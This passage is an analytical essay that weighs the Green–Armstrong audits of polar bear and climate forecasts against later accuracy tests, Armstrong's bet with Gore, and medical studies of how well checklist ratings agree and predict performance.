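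The world report, built on one person's judgement, oddly scored better than the Beaufort report, which was built on measured survival and births. The auditors' choice of relevant principles may partly explain this. In 2007 Green and Armstrong had called out-of-sample testing indispensable, and they counted its absence from the Beaufort report as a clear violation. But the auditors did not include it among the 116 principles they thought relevant to the world report.

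The procedure was better than in 2007. This time three people rated each report independently, and they sent the USGS authors a draft, asking for corrections and missing information. Amstrup answered, "We all decline to offer preview comments", and suggested that the journal use him and his colleagues as referees. Their refusal was unfortunate, because they could have filled many of the 41 gaps in the ratings.

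The scientists may have distrusted the auditors' motives. The State of Alaska, which opposed the listing, had paid the auditors $9,998 to assess the forecasts. The auditors disclosed the payment and wrote that nobody had funded their later work on the paper. In *Steven C. Amstrup, USGS, rebutts Armstrong et al. in Interfaces* (2009), Amstrup described the contract as a job to justify the state's position.

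The auditors had marked all nine reports as violating "Make sure forecasts are independent of politics". Their evidence was a header on the title pages, which described the work as a science strategy "to Support" the government's "Polar Bear Listing Decision". In a commentary printed with the audit, the business professor James Cochran answered that every report stated that its purpose was to inform the decision. He also found no policy recommendations in the two reports, although the auditors had said there were some. Cochran was right about the header, since one can support a decision without favouring either result. A contract with an interested party is a stronger reason to suspect bias than a header is.

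### Five disputed ratings

The auditors were plainly right about "Obtain forecasts from heterogeneous experts", since the world report had used only one expert. Amstrup and colleagues called their model first-generation and planned to add other experts' judgements. They didn't expect this to change the outlook fundamentally, because everyone agrees that polar bears depend on sea ice. But experts who agree on that can still disagree about how many bears will die and how soon. Cochran worried about the same narrowness across the whole project. The nine reports had 36 author credits but only 17 authors, and Amstrup had worked on six.

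The auditors also had the stronger argument about "Obtain all of the important data". The Beaufort team had linked survival to ice using five years of observations, and the auditors thought it impossible to estimate a causal relationship from so few. Amstrup, Caswell and colleagues (2009), in *Rebuttal of "Polar Bear Population Forecasts"*, attributed such criticisms to misconceptions about the Arctic, the bears or the statistics. Each year's survival rate came from many bears, but catching more bears in a year only improves the estimate for that year. Learning how survival changes with the ice requires more years. If seals happened to be scarce for some other reason in the two years with the least ice, the resulting drop in survival would look like an effect of the ice. Running 10,000 simulations doesn't help, because they all depend on the same five years. Paul Goodwin, a forecasting researcher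 who wrote another of the commentaries, thought it inadvisable in any field to estimate a causal relationship from five observations.

However, the auditors also marked the Beaufort report down on "Update models frequently" for leaving out 2006, though they had credited it with following "Obtain the most recent data". Marking it down looks like a mistake. A companion report on the same bears covers 2001 to 2006, but six seasons of captures give only five yearly survival rates, because researchers have to look for a bear again at the end of the year to find out whether it survived. The team would have needed captures from 2007 to estimate survival after the summer of 2006. The rule is sensible, but a rater has to know how capture studies work to apply it.

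The dispute over "Match the model to the underlying phenomena" concerned sea ice. Hunter's team had forecast conditions in the Southern Beaufort Sea using the combined ice over five Arctic seas. The auditors objected that each sea has its own geography and weather. The team had already explained that climate models can't give suitable forecasts for such a small area, that the five seas had similar ice dynamics, and that they assumed only a similar general trend. Combining the seas is a reasonable way to approximate the trend, though it adds uncertainty about any one sea. To support their objection, the auditors needed evidence that the trends differed, but they didn't give any.

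The auditors also rejected climate models as a source of any sea-ice forecast, largely because of their own 2007 audit. The polar bear scientists replied in their rebuttal, quoted in Hot Topic's *Bear necessities* (2009), that the auditors had "chosen to believe, despite the laws of physics", that greenhouse gases from human activity don't warm the world. That was unfair, because the auditors' stated position was that nobody could forecast the climate. But the rebuttal's reference list includes a better answer, a 2007 paper called "Arctic sea ice decline: Faster than forecast". The ice had declined faster than the models forecast, so a no-change forecast would have been further off.

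Under "Use all important variables", the auditors complained that the forecasters had neglected the bears' ability to adapt. They argued that polar bears had survived a warm period about 125,000 years ago, when there was less summer ice, and might find food on land. One of their sources on new foods describes a single wild bear catching fish. The rebuttal cited chemical studies of what bears on shore had eaten, including "Polar bears make little use of terrestrial food webs", and research into how hard it is for other bears to live on plants and fruit. On this evidence, food on land is unlikely to replace seals for most polar bears. The species' survival through the ancient warm period doesn't show how many bears survived, so it is compatible with a loss of two-thirds. Still, the auditors were right that adaptation matters. Bears around Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, appear to be in better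 condition than they were 25 years ago, despite losing a lot of ice.

### "Too ambiguous and subjective"

Amstrup and colleagues ended by criticizing the checklist itself, calling its principles "too ambiguous and subjective" for auditing scientific work. They wrote that anyone can claim to have a set of principles and then criticize other people for violating them. This argument ignores the experiments behind some of the principles, but the auditors' own ratings support the charge of ambiguity.

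Two competent readers could give the world report opposite scores on the principle "When assessing prediction intervals, list possible outcomes and assess their likelihoods". (A prediction interval is a range that should contain the result with a stated probability.) One could score it +2 because it lists five outcomes for the bears and a probability for each. The other could take "outcomes" to mean the different ways events might unfold, such as bears learning to feed on land in summer, which the forecaster is supposed to think through before deciding how wide the range should be. If that reader found no such list in the report, the score would be −2. The auditors recorded a clear violation, although they had described the five outcomes and their probabilities a few pages earlier. They explained how they understood the principle only when discussing the Beaufort report, where they said the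 team had overlooked adaptation.

The rule "Be conservative in situations of high uncertainty or instability" has a similar problem. Armstrong and colleagues explain that being conservative means moving a forecast toward no change, or toward a well-established trend. But they don't say what should stay the same. If the number of bears should, a forecast of steep decline breaks the rule. If the number of bears per square kilometre of ice should, the conservative forecast is a decline whenever the ice shrinks.

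Cochran applied the principle to the policymakers and concluded that protecting the bears' habitat was the conservative choice. The auditors replied that his view and theirs were "diametrically opposed". They meant that forecasters should predict small changes when uncertainty is high, and added that governments should then avoid major policy changes. Research on forecast errors can test whether predicting small changes is more accurate, but it can't settle what governments should do, because that depends on who should bear the risk of being wrong. Goodwin argued that even if no change is the best single forecast, greater uncertainty should widen the range around it, and that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe decline might justify listing the bears.

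The auditors admitted that many ratings were subjective, but said that their first-round ratings substantially agreed and that they readily reached consensus by the third round. They published no figure for the agreement, and colleagues who have worked together on a checklist may share interpretations of it that a stranger wouldn't.

They had also asked reviewers for evidence that the principles don't apply to the physical sciences, and had received no useful response. Most of the experts who wrote the principles were business or economic forecasters, but Goodwin thought the principles carried over to the physical sciences because forecasters in both fields extrapolate noisy data, model complex systems and rely on expert judgement. That seems right for the plainer rules, since two people could agree on whether a forecast came from one expert or ten, whatever the subject.

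### The ice and the bears since then

Arctic sea ice has continued to shrink. In the satellite record, which began in 1979, every summer from 2007 to 2025 ended with less ice than any summer before 2007.

The evidence on the bears is much poorer. In NRDC's *The Polar Bear, Climate Change's Poster Child, Ignites Controversy*, the biologist Andrew Derocher says that all 19 populations are losing habitat and three have declined markedly, but that many of the others lack good data. Older figures are even less reliable. Some writers report a fivefold increase since the 1950s, but Notes from the Road's *Chris Dorsey's Polar Bear Argument is Reheated Denial* traces the starting figure of 5,000 bears to conjecture attributed to a Soviet expedition.

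The zoologist Susan Crockford has argued that summer ice fell to levels nobody expected until 2050, and that the predicted loss of two-thirds of the bears didn't follow. Amstrup, reviewing the article for the fact-checking site Science Feedback, said it was "composed of misstatements". The forecast was for mid-century, so it hasn't failed yet, and a long-lived species may take years to respond. But the forecast was conditional on ice loss, so if low summer ice came early without a steep decline in bears, that is some evidence that the network overestimated the effect of ice loss.

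Crockford's newer figures need care too. In her 2023 briefing, she reports that the Southern Hudson Bay population grew by 30% in five years, adding 223 bears to the world total. She also suggests that an apparent decline in Western Hudson Bay was just bears moving into neighbouring areas. If they moved into Southern Hudson Bay, they are part of the increase there, and the world total didn't rise by 223.

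The closest check on Hunter's model comes from the Southern Beaufort Sea. USGS biologists later estimated that the population fell by 25 to 50 percent in the mid-2000s, leaving about 900 bears in 2010. But survival began to improve in 2007, a year with very little summer ice, and the biologists couldn't say why. Hunter's team was right to expect a decline, but five years of data had made the link between ice and survival look simpler than it was.

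## How did the audited climate forecasts turn out?

In 2025 the world's surface was about half a degree Celsius warmer than in 2007, the year of the audit. The climate panel had projected roughly 0.2°C per decade, or 0.36°C over those 18 years, while the auditors recommended a forecast of no change. The panel was closer. That doesn't show whether the auditors' complaints were sound, because a poorly tested forecast can still come true. Other forecasting researchers later ran the kind of comparison the auditors had asked for, and the results supported some of those complaints.

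### The no-change forecast

In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) tested how accurate a no-change forecast would have been in the past. They took the UK Met Office's record of world temperature from 1850 to 2007 and used each year's figure as the forecast for every later year, up to 100 years ahead, which gave 10,750 forecasts. The average error, in either direction, was 0.18°C at 20 years and 0.24°C at 50 years. The largest error was 1.08°C, for a forecast of 1998 made 87 years earlier.

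They concluded that even perfect forecasts would be unlikely to help policymakers, because there was little error left to remove. But the errors were small because the temperature had changed little for most of that period. The panel was forecasting a much larger change, so the small past errors don't show that an accurate forecast of that change would be unhelpful.

To their credit, Green and colleagues also committed to a forecast. They predicted that the global mean temperature in each year for the rest of the century would be within 0.5°C of the 2008 figure. That forecast had failed by 2023. In the main surface records, 2023, 2024 and 2025 were all roughly 0.6°C or more above 2008.

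### Where "seven times" came from

In 1990 and 1992 the panel forecast warming of about 0.03°C a year if emissions continued as usual. Green and colleagues imagined scientists in 1850 noticing the growth of industry and making the same forecast. They made forecasts from each year between 1850 and 1974, adding 0.03°C for every year ahead, for up to 100 years but not beyond 1975. Overall, the errors of these 7,550 forecasts were 7.67 times as large as those of the no-change forecast. They were 1.45 times as large for the first ten years ahead and 12.6 times as large for years 91 to 100.

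The result follows mostly from arithmetic. Warming of 0.03°C a year comes to 3°C in a century, but the world warmed by only about 0.3°C between 1850 and 1975, so any straight-line forecast that steep will miss by a lot over that period.

The panel's figure was a conditional forecast, and the condition didn't hold before 1975. Green and colleagues argued that it did, because greenhouse gases were already growing exponentially. Exponential growth in the concentration of carbon dioxide should produce steady warming, but the speed of the warming depends on the rate of growth. The concentration rose from about 285 parts per million in 1850 to 330 in 1975, or 0.12% a year, and then to about 425 by 2025, or 0.5% a year. So the theory they were testing implies that carbon dioxide warmed the world about a quarter as fast from 1850 to 1975 as it did over the next 50 years.

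*Benchmark Forecasts for Climate Change*, an earlier version by Green and Soon (2008), called this exercise a backcast. A real backcast would have run a climate model with the greenhouse gas concentrations of the time, and nobody ran a model here. The exercise would be a good test of the belief that the world warms by 0.03°C a year regardless of emissions. Green and colleagues were also right that a century-long forecast needs a longer test than the 17 years then available.

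Those 17 years allowed an out-of-sample test, in which the panel's 0.03°C rate was slightly more accurate than a forecast of no change. When Green and colleagues made forecasts from every year between 1991 and 2007, the panel's errors were 16% smaller on the Met Office record and 5% smaller on a satellite record. When they started only from 1991, the two methods had almost equal errors on the Met Office record, but the panel's errors were 82% larger on the satellite record. That was an awkward starting year because the Pinatubo eruption cooled the next two.

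### Fildes and Kourentzes make the comparison

Robert Fildes, who had previously written with Armstrong, and Nikolaos Kourentzes were forecasting researchers at Lancaster University. In *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (2011), they agreed with the auditors that climate modellers had seldom, if ever, formally compared the accuracy of their forecasts. They found one climate model with a usable record, the Met Office Hadley Centre's DePreSys. Its operators start each forecast from the observed state of the air and ocean, and they had made forecasts up to ten years ahead from a series of past dates.

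Fildes and Kourentzes set it against several cheap statistical methods. Besides no change, they tried versions of exponential smoothing, which gives recent years more weight. One of these, Holt's method, also extends the recent trend. They tried autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values, and two small neural networks. One network used only past temperatures and the other also used yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. For each forecast they fitted the methods only to data from 1850 up to the date of the forecast. These were the average errors, in °C, for the years shown:

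| | 10 years ahead, 1948–2007 | 10 years ahead, 1992–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1958–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1978–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.152 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.273 |
| Holt's trend method | 0.184 | 0.088 | 0.355 | 0.306 |
| Network, temperature only | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.200 | 0.175 |
| Network with emissions | 0.154 | 0.088 | 0.195 | 0.131 |
| Average of the statistical forecasts | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.212 |
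| DePreSys | – | 0.127 | – | – |
| Number of forecasts | 60 | 16 | 50 | 30 |

On the 16 forecasts where Fildes and Kourentzes could compare every method, the climate model easily beat the no-change forecast, but Holt's method and both neural networks beat the climate model. The auditors were right that a simple method could compete with a complex model at ten years, but they picked the wrong simple method. At one to four years ahead, the climate model was the most accurate. Fildes and Kourentzes didn't find the arguments for no change strong at 10 to 20 years, and the errors of the no-change forecast grew as the test years approached the present. Forecasting 20 years ahead for 2002 to 2007, it missed by 0.386°C on average, compared with 0.125°C for the neural network that used emissions.

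Fildes and Kourentzes also tested whether the statistical methods captured anything that the climate model didn't. Combining the model's forecasts with those from Holt's method cut the typical error by 18%, which suggests that the model hadn't fully captured the recent trend. However, they fitted the combination to the same 16 forecasts they used to score it, so the gain might well shrink on new data.

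Local forecasts were much worse. At six places around the world, the average of several climate models had errors 2.7 times as large as those of a no-change forecast at ten years ahead. The simulations didn't start from observed conditions, so they weren't designed to make such forecasts, but Fildes and Kourentzes pointed out that agencies were using such output to plan for local effects.

The climate scientist Noel Keenlyside welcomed the effort but doubted the results. Keenlyside (2011), in *Commentary on "Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change"*, objected that there were too few independent forecasts and that the ranking of methods depended heavily on the period. The ranking does change in the table, where Holt's method is the worst of those shown at ten years over 1948 to 2007 but ties for best over 1992 to 2007. Sixteen ten-year forecasts for consecutive years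 also overlap so much that they amount to perhaps two independent tests.

Keenlyside's other objection was that a ten-year test may be weak evidence of how accurate a forecast for 2100 is, because the oceans' present state matters much less over a century than over a decade. Fildes and Kourentzes had written that it was "surely not plausible" for models to do poorly over decades and well over longer periods. Keenlyside's distinction explains how this could happen, but it isn't evidence that the models are good over longer periods.

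### Why a good record isn't enough

Fildes and Kourentzes value accuracy highly, but they argued that past accuracy alone can't validate a climate model. People want to use these models for a world with twice the carbon dioxide of any year in the temperature record. A method may have forecast well under the old conditions because of a pattern that won't hold under the new ones.

One example from their own results is the network that used only past temperatures. Over 1978 to 2007, its errors at 20 years ahead were about a third smaller than those of a no-change forecast. From 2007, it forecast that the world would *cool* by 0.35°C by 2027. A user would have found no warning in its record, and examining the network's internal numbers wouldn't have helped, because they don't correspond to anything in the atmosphere.

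Researchers can test several parts of a climate model separately. Fildes and Kourentzes distinguish "black-box" validation, which compares a model's inputs and outputs with what happened, from "white-box" validation, which tests the steps in between. In a climate model, those steps include how much of the emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air, how much heat it traps and how much of that heat the oceans absorb. The physical laws behind these steps should still hold when there is more carbon dioxide. Modellers should also check that the whole model responds plausibly to conditions outside the observed range. In one large experiment, researchers doubled the carbon dioxide in many versions of a model, and some versions responded extremely or even cooled.

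These checks have limits too. Modellers understand clouds poorly and set some of the numbers in their models by judgement. Parts of a model that work separately may also work badly together, so Fildes and Kourentzes treat forecasting accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for guiding policy.

They then called the "primary emphasis" on controlling carbon dioxide misguided, but one climate model's trouble with ten-year trends doesn't show that. They had also found that including emissions improved the 20-year forecasts over recent decades. They argued, too, that averaging a climate model with Holt's method would halve the estimated effect of carbon dioxide. But Holt's method has no term for carbon dioxide. It extends recent warming whatever the cause, so its forecasts aren't evidence that carbon dioxide has no effect.

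### The auditors' reply

*Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, an unpublished manuscript by Green, Soon and Armstrong (2013), reanalysed the Lancaster forecasts, using 1,190 forecasts from each method that Fildes and Kourentzes had supplied. The no-change method's errors were 2% smaller than the average for the six other methods. For forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead, those six methods were nearly 8% less accurate than the no-change method. The manuscript proposed shrinking any forecast trend toward zero after the tenth year, which cut the errors by almost 3%.

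These figures are a good reason not to extend a short trend too far. But the average for the six methods includes Holt's, which did very badly at 20 years, and a sensible forecaster wouldn't rely on a method picked at random. According to the reply itself, the combined forecast's errors were 8% smaller than those of the no-change forecast over the full range of 1 to 20 years.

The reply also misreported the comparison with climate models. It stated that the worst of the six methods had less than half the error of the panel's forecasts at ten years. That fits the results for the six local sites, but in the global test the worst method had an error of 0.220°C, compared with 0.127°C for the climate model.

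Green and colleagues had a better point about causes. They noted that world temperature had a correlation of 0.86 with carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2008, and of 0.84 with the price of US postage. The correlations alone give a forecaster no good reason to prefer one to the other. The reason to prefer carbon dioxide is that physicists have measured how it absorbs heat, while there is no known way for postage prices to affect temperature. So the example supports checking a model's physical parts, although Green and colleagues used it to argue for great caution about including causes in forecasts at all.

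### How past projections have done

The fullest evaluation, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020), compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with temperatures up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too warm and three were too cool. Gavin Schmidt, who had mocked the audit in 2007, was one of the paper's four authors.

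They also scored each projection against a forecast of no change. A score of 1 means the projection matched the observed trend perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than no change. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a model projected 0.26°C, the model's error is 0.06°C and the no-change forecast's error is 0.20°C, so the score is 1 − 0.06/0.20, or 0.7. The average score was 0.69. Every projection beat the no-change forecast, including the panel's 1990 report (0.63) and, in a supplementary analysis, the 2007 report that Green and Armstrong had audited (0.56). The 2007 report's score is less reliable because it covers only ten years.

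A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than it assumed. For example, the middle scenario that James Hansen and his NASA colleagues published in 1988 overestimated warming by about 54%, largely because it assumed higher levels of methane and industrial gases than actually occurred. To separate the two causes, Hausfather and colleagues compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra trapped heat. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. This adjustment is the right way to judge a conditional forecast, but the unadjusted scores also matter, because anyone who used Hansen's scenario to plan for 2017 would have expected too much warming.

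Some of the early models were accurate partly by luck. Several from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made the projected air temperature rise too fast, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it rise too slowly. An auditor who looked only at their forecasts would have missed both mistakes.

Keenlyside's complaint about independence also applies to these 17 projections. They all concern the same planet over overlapping decades, so they are much weaker evidence than 17 independent successes. But they all forecast warming, and some date from the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

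The no-change forecast looks no better with newer data. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, ranks 2025 as the third-warmest year since 1850, at 1.34°C above the average for 1850 to 1900. Berkeley Earth's *Global Temperature Report for 2025* gives 1.44°C, even though the year began and ended with La Niña, a cool phase of the tropical Pacific. The panel's 1990 rate would have produced about 1.05°C of warming between 1990 and 2025. The world warmed by about 0.7°C, so the panel's rate was a large overestimate, but its error was only half that of the no-change forecast. The 2007 projection now looks slightly too low. According to Carbon Brief's *State of the climate*, the 2025 temperature was almost exactly the central estimate in the panel's latest assessment, published in 2021, though four years is a short test.

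Extending the past trend has also become riskier. Berkeley Earth thinks the warmth of 2023 to 2025 means the past rate of warming is no longer a reliable guide to future warming. Its *September 2026 Temperature Update* (2026) gave 2026 a better-than-even chance of being the warmest year on record.

### The bet that Gore didn't take

In 2007 Armstrong challenged Al Gore, the former US vice president, to a bet on the next ten years of temperatures. According to the terms quoted by Econlib, the stake was $20,000 and Armstrong would forecast no change. Under a draft of the bet reproduced in HotWhopper's *The spectacular failure of 2007 climate* (2018), Gore could choose any fully disclosed climate model. Gore declined, but Armstrong tracked the "bet" on a website. He assigned Gore a forecast of 0.3°C of warming per decade and used a satellite record of the lower atmosphere kept by the University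 of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH). In *A Friendly Bet on Global Warming*, Armstrong wrote that he had expected somewhat less than a 70% chance of winning.

He declared himself the winner in early 2018. Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says* reported that a forecast of no change had been closer to actual temperatures in more of the months from 2008 to 2017, although the forecast of warming had been closer in the last two years.

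The result depended on the warming rate used for Gore's line. Moyhu's *Weirdness from Armstrong/Green* (2018) pointed out that the panel's 2007 report had projected about 0.2°C per decade, and that this was for surface temperatures. A trend is closer to no change than to Gore's line if it is below 0.15°C per decade when the line rises by 0.3°C, or below 0.10°C when it rises by 0.2°C. Armstrong and Green estimated the actual trend in two ways, getting 0.153°C and 0.114°C, and preferred the lower figure. They would have lost on either estimate against the panel's then-current projection of 0.2°C.

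Armstrong and Green's estimates also depended on the starting point. Both lines began at the 2007 average, but by that December the temperature had already fallen almost 0.2°C below it, and 2008 was cold, so the early months were closer to the lower line. An ordinary trend fitted to 2008–2017 is about three times their figure of 0.153°C per decade. One of Moyhu's readers got close to that figure by forcing the trend line to start at the 2007 average.

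That steep trend favors the other side, since the decade began cold and ended soon after a strong El Niño. Ten years is too short to establish a reliable trend in this record. UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (2026) gives a trend of 0.16°C per decade for the whole period since December 1978. A forecast of no change misses that by 0.16°C, a forecast of 0.3°C per decade by 0.14°C, and a forecast of 0.2°C per decade by only 0.04°C. Armstrong had assigned Gore the 0.3°C rate, which a no-change forecast could plausibly beat.

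Counting months made the result noisier still, because a single cold spell can make the no-change forecast the closer one for many months in a row. Schmidt found in RealClimate's *Don't climate bet against the house* (2021) that the satellite trend from 2007 to 2020 exceeded even 0.3°C per decade. By then the no-change forecast was behind on yearly figures and had nearly lost its lead on monthly ones.

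Schmidt also described bets that both sides had accepted. In one, the climate scientist James Annan bet two Russian scientists $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003. Annan won, but the Russians hadn't paid him. Comparing multi-year averages is a better design because the result depends less on one warm or cold year.

### Which complaints held up

The auditors were right in their most important complaint, that the panel hadn't shown how its long-term forecasts compared with those from other methods. Fildes and Kourentzes found the same gap four years later. Other researchers checked individual projections against later temperatures, some as early as 2007, but Hausfather and colleagues still wrote that nobody had systematically reviewed the performance of past models.

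Fildes and Kourentzes also agreed with the auditors that much of the model-building relied on judgement, and that calling forecasts "projections" helped modellers avoid discussing accuracy. The auditors were partly right to complain about complexity. Simple methods competed with a complex model in ten-year forecasts, and some very simple climate models from the 1970s forecast decades of warming quite well, though those models included carbon dioxide.

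The auditors were wrong to conclude that forecasts of warming were no more credible than forecasts of cooling. Their recommendation to forecast no change also failed. That forecast had done well when carbon dioxide was rising about a quarter as fast. The auditors needed the physics they had set aside to know that this difference mattered, because the temperature record couldn't show it.

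## Do checklist scores agree between raters, and do they predict accuracy?

The temperature record tested only one audit of one set of forecasts. To learn whether forecasts with low checklist scores usually do badly, researchers need many raters and many forecasts with known outcomes. Medicine comes closest to having both, because reviewers use checklists to decide which clinical trials and risk formulas doctors should trust. Medical raters often disagreed until they had trained together on the subject. A few statistical items helped predict which formulas would perform worse than expected on new patients, but total scores on general quality scales were a poor guide.

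### Equal totals can hide disagreement

Suppose two people audit a forecast against ten principles. One marks principles 1 to 8 as violated and the other marks 3 to 10. Both report eight violations, but they disagree on four of the ten principles.

Six matches out of ten may sound tolerable, but two raters who each marked eight items at random would match on 6.8 of them on average. Cohen's kappa is therefore negative:

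kappa = (0.60 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = −0.25

Kappa would have been 1 if both raters had left the same two items unmarked, and about 0.38 if only one of the unmarked items had been the same, although each rater's total would still have been eight.

Similar averages, such as the climate auditors' −1.37 and −1.35, can hide disagreement in the same way. The auditors could show how closely they agreed by publishing the scores each rater gave before they discussed them. The final ratings can't show this because the raters had reached agreement through discussion by then.

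Consistent totals are sometimes enough. *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, a psychology experiment on learning, aimed to compare the average test scores of different groups. It notes that kappa is stricter than this purpose requires, and also reports the correlation between two markers' totals for the same students (0.97 in one condition and 0.93 in the other). But that check needs many test papers. An audit of a single forecast yields one total per rater, and critics then quote its individual items as findings.

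### How well medical raters agree

Raters use Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool to assess how a trial might have gone wrong, for example because the people measuring the results knew which treatment each patient had received. They read the published article and rate the risk as low, high or unclear. *RoB 2*, the paper that introduced a revised version of the tool, notes that studies of the original found only moderate reliability.

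Agreement between raters remained low with the revised tool. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four people rate 70 trials independently. Kappa was 0.16 for the overall judgement. It was 0.45 for questions about randomization, but only 0.04 for some questions about departures from the planned treatment. One of the main difficulties was that the raters didn't know enough about the trials' topics.

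Training helps a great deal. In *Effect of standardized training*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned four physical therapy doctoral students to two pairs. One pair heard an hour-long lecture and received optional reading. The other pair heard the same lecture, then received written rules for judging trials on knee pain and practised on ten articles with feedback, which took about eight hours in all. All four students then rated the same 56 trials.

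Two other teams trained their raters partway through their studies. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, tried the revised tool on five trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis, wrote instructions for that topic, and rated the five trials again before moving on to 11 more. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, by Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), six raters used PROBAST, a checklist for formulas that predict a patient's risk of disease. They assessed 20 studies with only the published guidance and another 22 after training.

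| | What the raters judged | Little or no training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Costa and colleagues | Separate items, within each pair | 0 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Minozzi and colleagues (2022) | Overall risk | −0.15 | 0.11, then 0.42 |
| Kaiser and colleagues | Overall risk | 0.07 | 0.48 |

(The last row uses a relative of kappa called AC1, which depends less on how lopsided the ratings are.)

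The students' near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. The two trained students always agreed with each other on whether the people measuring the results knew who had received which treatment. But their kappa with a pair of experienced raters on the same question was only 0.41, even though one of those raters had trained them. The study was also a small pilot, with only two students in each group.

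Kaiser and colleagues warn that a group that discusses its ratings develops its own standard, and another group with the same checklist may settle on a different one. Before training, agreement within their own pairs of raters ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 on the overall judgement, so an audit with only two raters may show good or bad agreement by luck. They also found that some studies of other tools had reported higher agreement, but the raters in those studies had helped to develop the tool or had received tailored guidance. So even a high kappa between Green and Armstrong, who had helped to develop their rating program, wouldn't show that outside raters would give the same ratings.

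The evidence suggests that separate teams often rate the same studies differently. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared Cochrane reviewers' ratings of physical therapy trials with those of a trained outside panel and found poor agreement. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* examined a Cochrane-style tool for studies without randomization and found that teams often disagreed even after each had reached its own consensus, especially about missing data and the measurement of outcomes.

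Good agreement also takes a lot of work. Minozzi's team spent about 40 hours on the trial run and the rating instructions for cannabis and multiple sclerosis. This work cut the average time to rate a study from nearly three hours to 41 minutes.

Much of that work consists of deciding what a general question means in a particular field. For example, one item on the original Cochrane tool is whether the therapists knew which treatment they were giving. The experienced raters in the knee-pain study judged 51 of the 56 trials to be at high risk on this item, because a physical therapist can hardly avoid knowing. But da Costa and colleagues point out that a trial can address the problem by having specialists in each treatment deliver it. A rater has to know the field to recognise that this design satisfies the item. The raters became more reliable by adapting the generic checklist to the field,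 and they needed domain experts to do so.

### Twenty-five scales and one drug

Raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Jüni and colleagues (1999) showed how much can depend on the choice of checklist. They took 17 trials that compared a newer form of the anti-clotting drug heparin with the standard form in surgical patients, and sorted them into high and low quality with each of 25 quality scales.

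With six of the scales, the newer drug showed a clear advantage in the low-quality trials but not in the high-quality ones. A reviewer using one of those scales would have concluded that the drug's apparent benefit came from bad research. Seven other scales gave the opposite result. Depending on the scale, the high-quality trials showed 10% to 37% fewer clots with the newer drug.

The total scores were not significantly associated with how well the drug appeared to work, but one item was. In trials where the people checking for clots knew which drug each patient had taken, the benefit looked 35% larger on average. That estimate is imprecise (plausible range 1% to 57%), and two other items showed no significant association, so luck may have played a part. But the link makes sense, since a doctor who hopes the new drug works may read an unclear scan in its favour. Combining that item with many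 others in a total score is likely to hide its effect.

### A checklist tested on new patients

The closest medical equivalent to a forecast is a clinical prediction model, a formula that turns facts such as age and blood pressure into a probability of, say, a stroke. Researchers build a model using one group of patients and can later test it on another. PROBAST is a checklist for judging such models, with 20 questions about the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. In *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (2021), Venema, Wessler and colleagues asked whether models with bad ratings did worse on new patients.

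Pairs of raters first applied the whole checklist to 102 models for heart disease, stroke and related conditions, working independently and without seeing the results of later tests. They rated a model at high risk of bias if it failed even one question, and 98 of the 102 received that rating.

The full checklist takes up to an hour and requires expertise in both the subject and the methods. So Venema and colleagues made a six-item version that a trained assistant could finish in about 15 minutes. It caught 96 of the 98 high-risk models and raised no false alarms. They used it on all 556 models in their registry that had been tested on new patients, and classed 527 as high risk, 20 as low risk and 9 as unclear.

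They measured accuracy by a model's AUC, which is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have a stroke than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. If a model's AUC falls from 0.70 on the original patients to 0.60 on new ones, it has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

The typical low-risk model lost 0.9% of its advantage on new patients, and the typical high-risk model lost 11.7%. After adjustment for other differences, such as how similar the new patients were to the old ones, the gap was about 17 percentage points (plausible range 6 to 28). That is a difference of 0.02 to 0.07 in AUC, depending on how good the model looked at first. Among the high-risk models, those with more faults generally lost more.

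This is evidence that a checklist can predict performance. The evidence is weakest for the low-risk group, which supplied only 28 of the 1,147 tests. Results for high-risk models also varied widely, and in a quarter of their tests the advantage over chance grew by at least 2.6%.

Nearly all of the bad ratings came from questions about the statistical analysis. Five of the six items in the short version are of this kind:

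- Did the researchers have enough patients with the outcome for the number of variables they considered?
- Did they handle measurements such as age properly, instead of cutting them crudely into groups?
- Did they deal properly with missing data?
- Did they avoid choosing variables by testing each one on its own?
- Did they correct for overfitting, which is a formula's tendency to match quirks of the patients used to build it?

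Between 39% and 77% of the first 102 models failed each of these, but only 4% failed the remaining item, on how the researchers assessed the outcome. Venema and colleagues had chosen all six items using expert opinion about which faults would do the most damage, so their result supports the items as a group but doesn't rank them.

The medical results give some indirect support to forecasting principles that guard against overfitting, such as "Do not use fit to develop the model" and the call for out-of-sample tests. They give no support to "Test the client's understanding of the methods". It is uncertain how far the support carries over to climate models, because they take much of their structure from physics, while a medical risk formula gets nearly all of its numbers from patient records.

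### Overstated accuracy or low accuracy?

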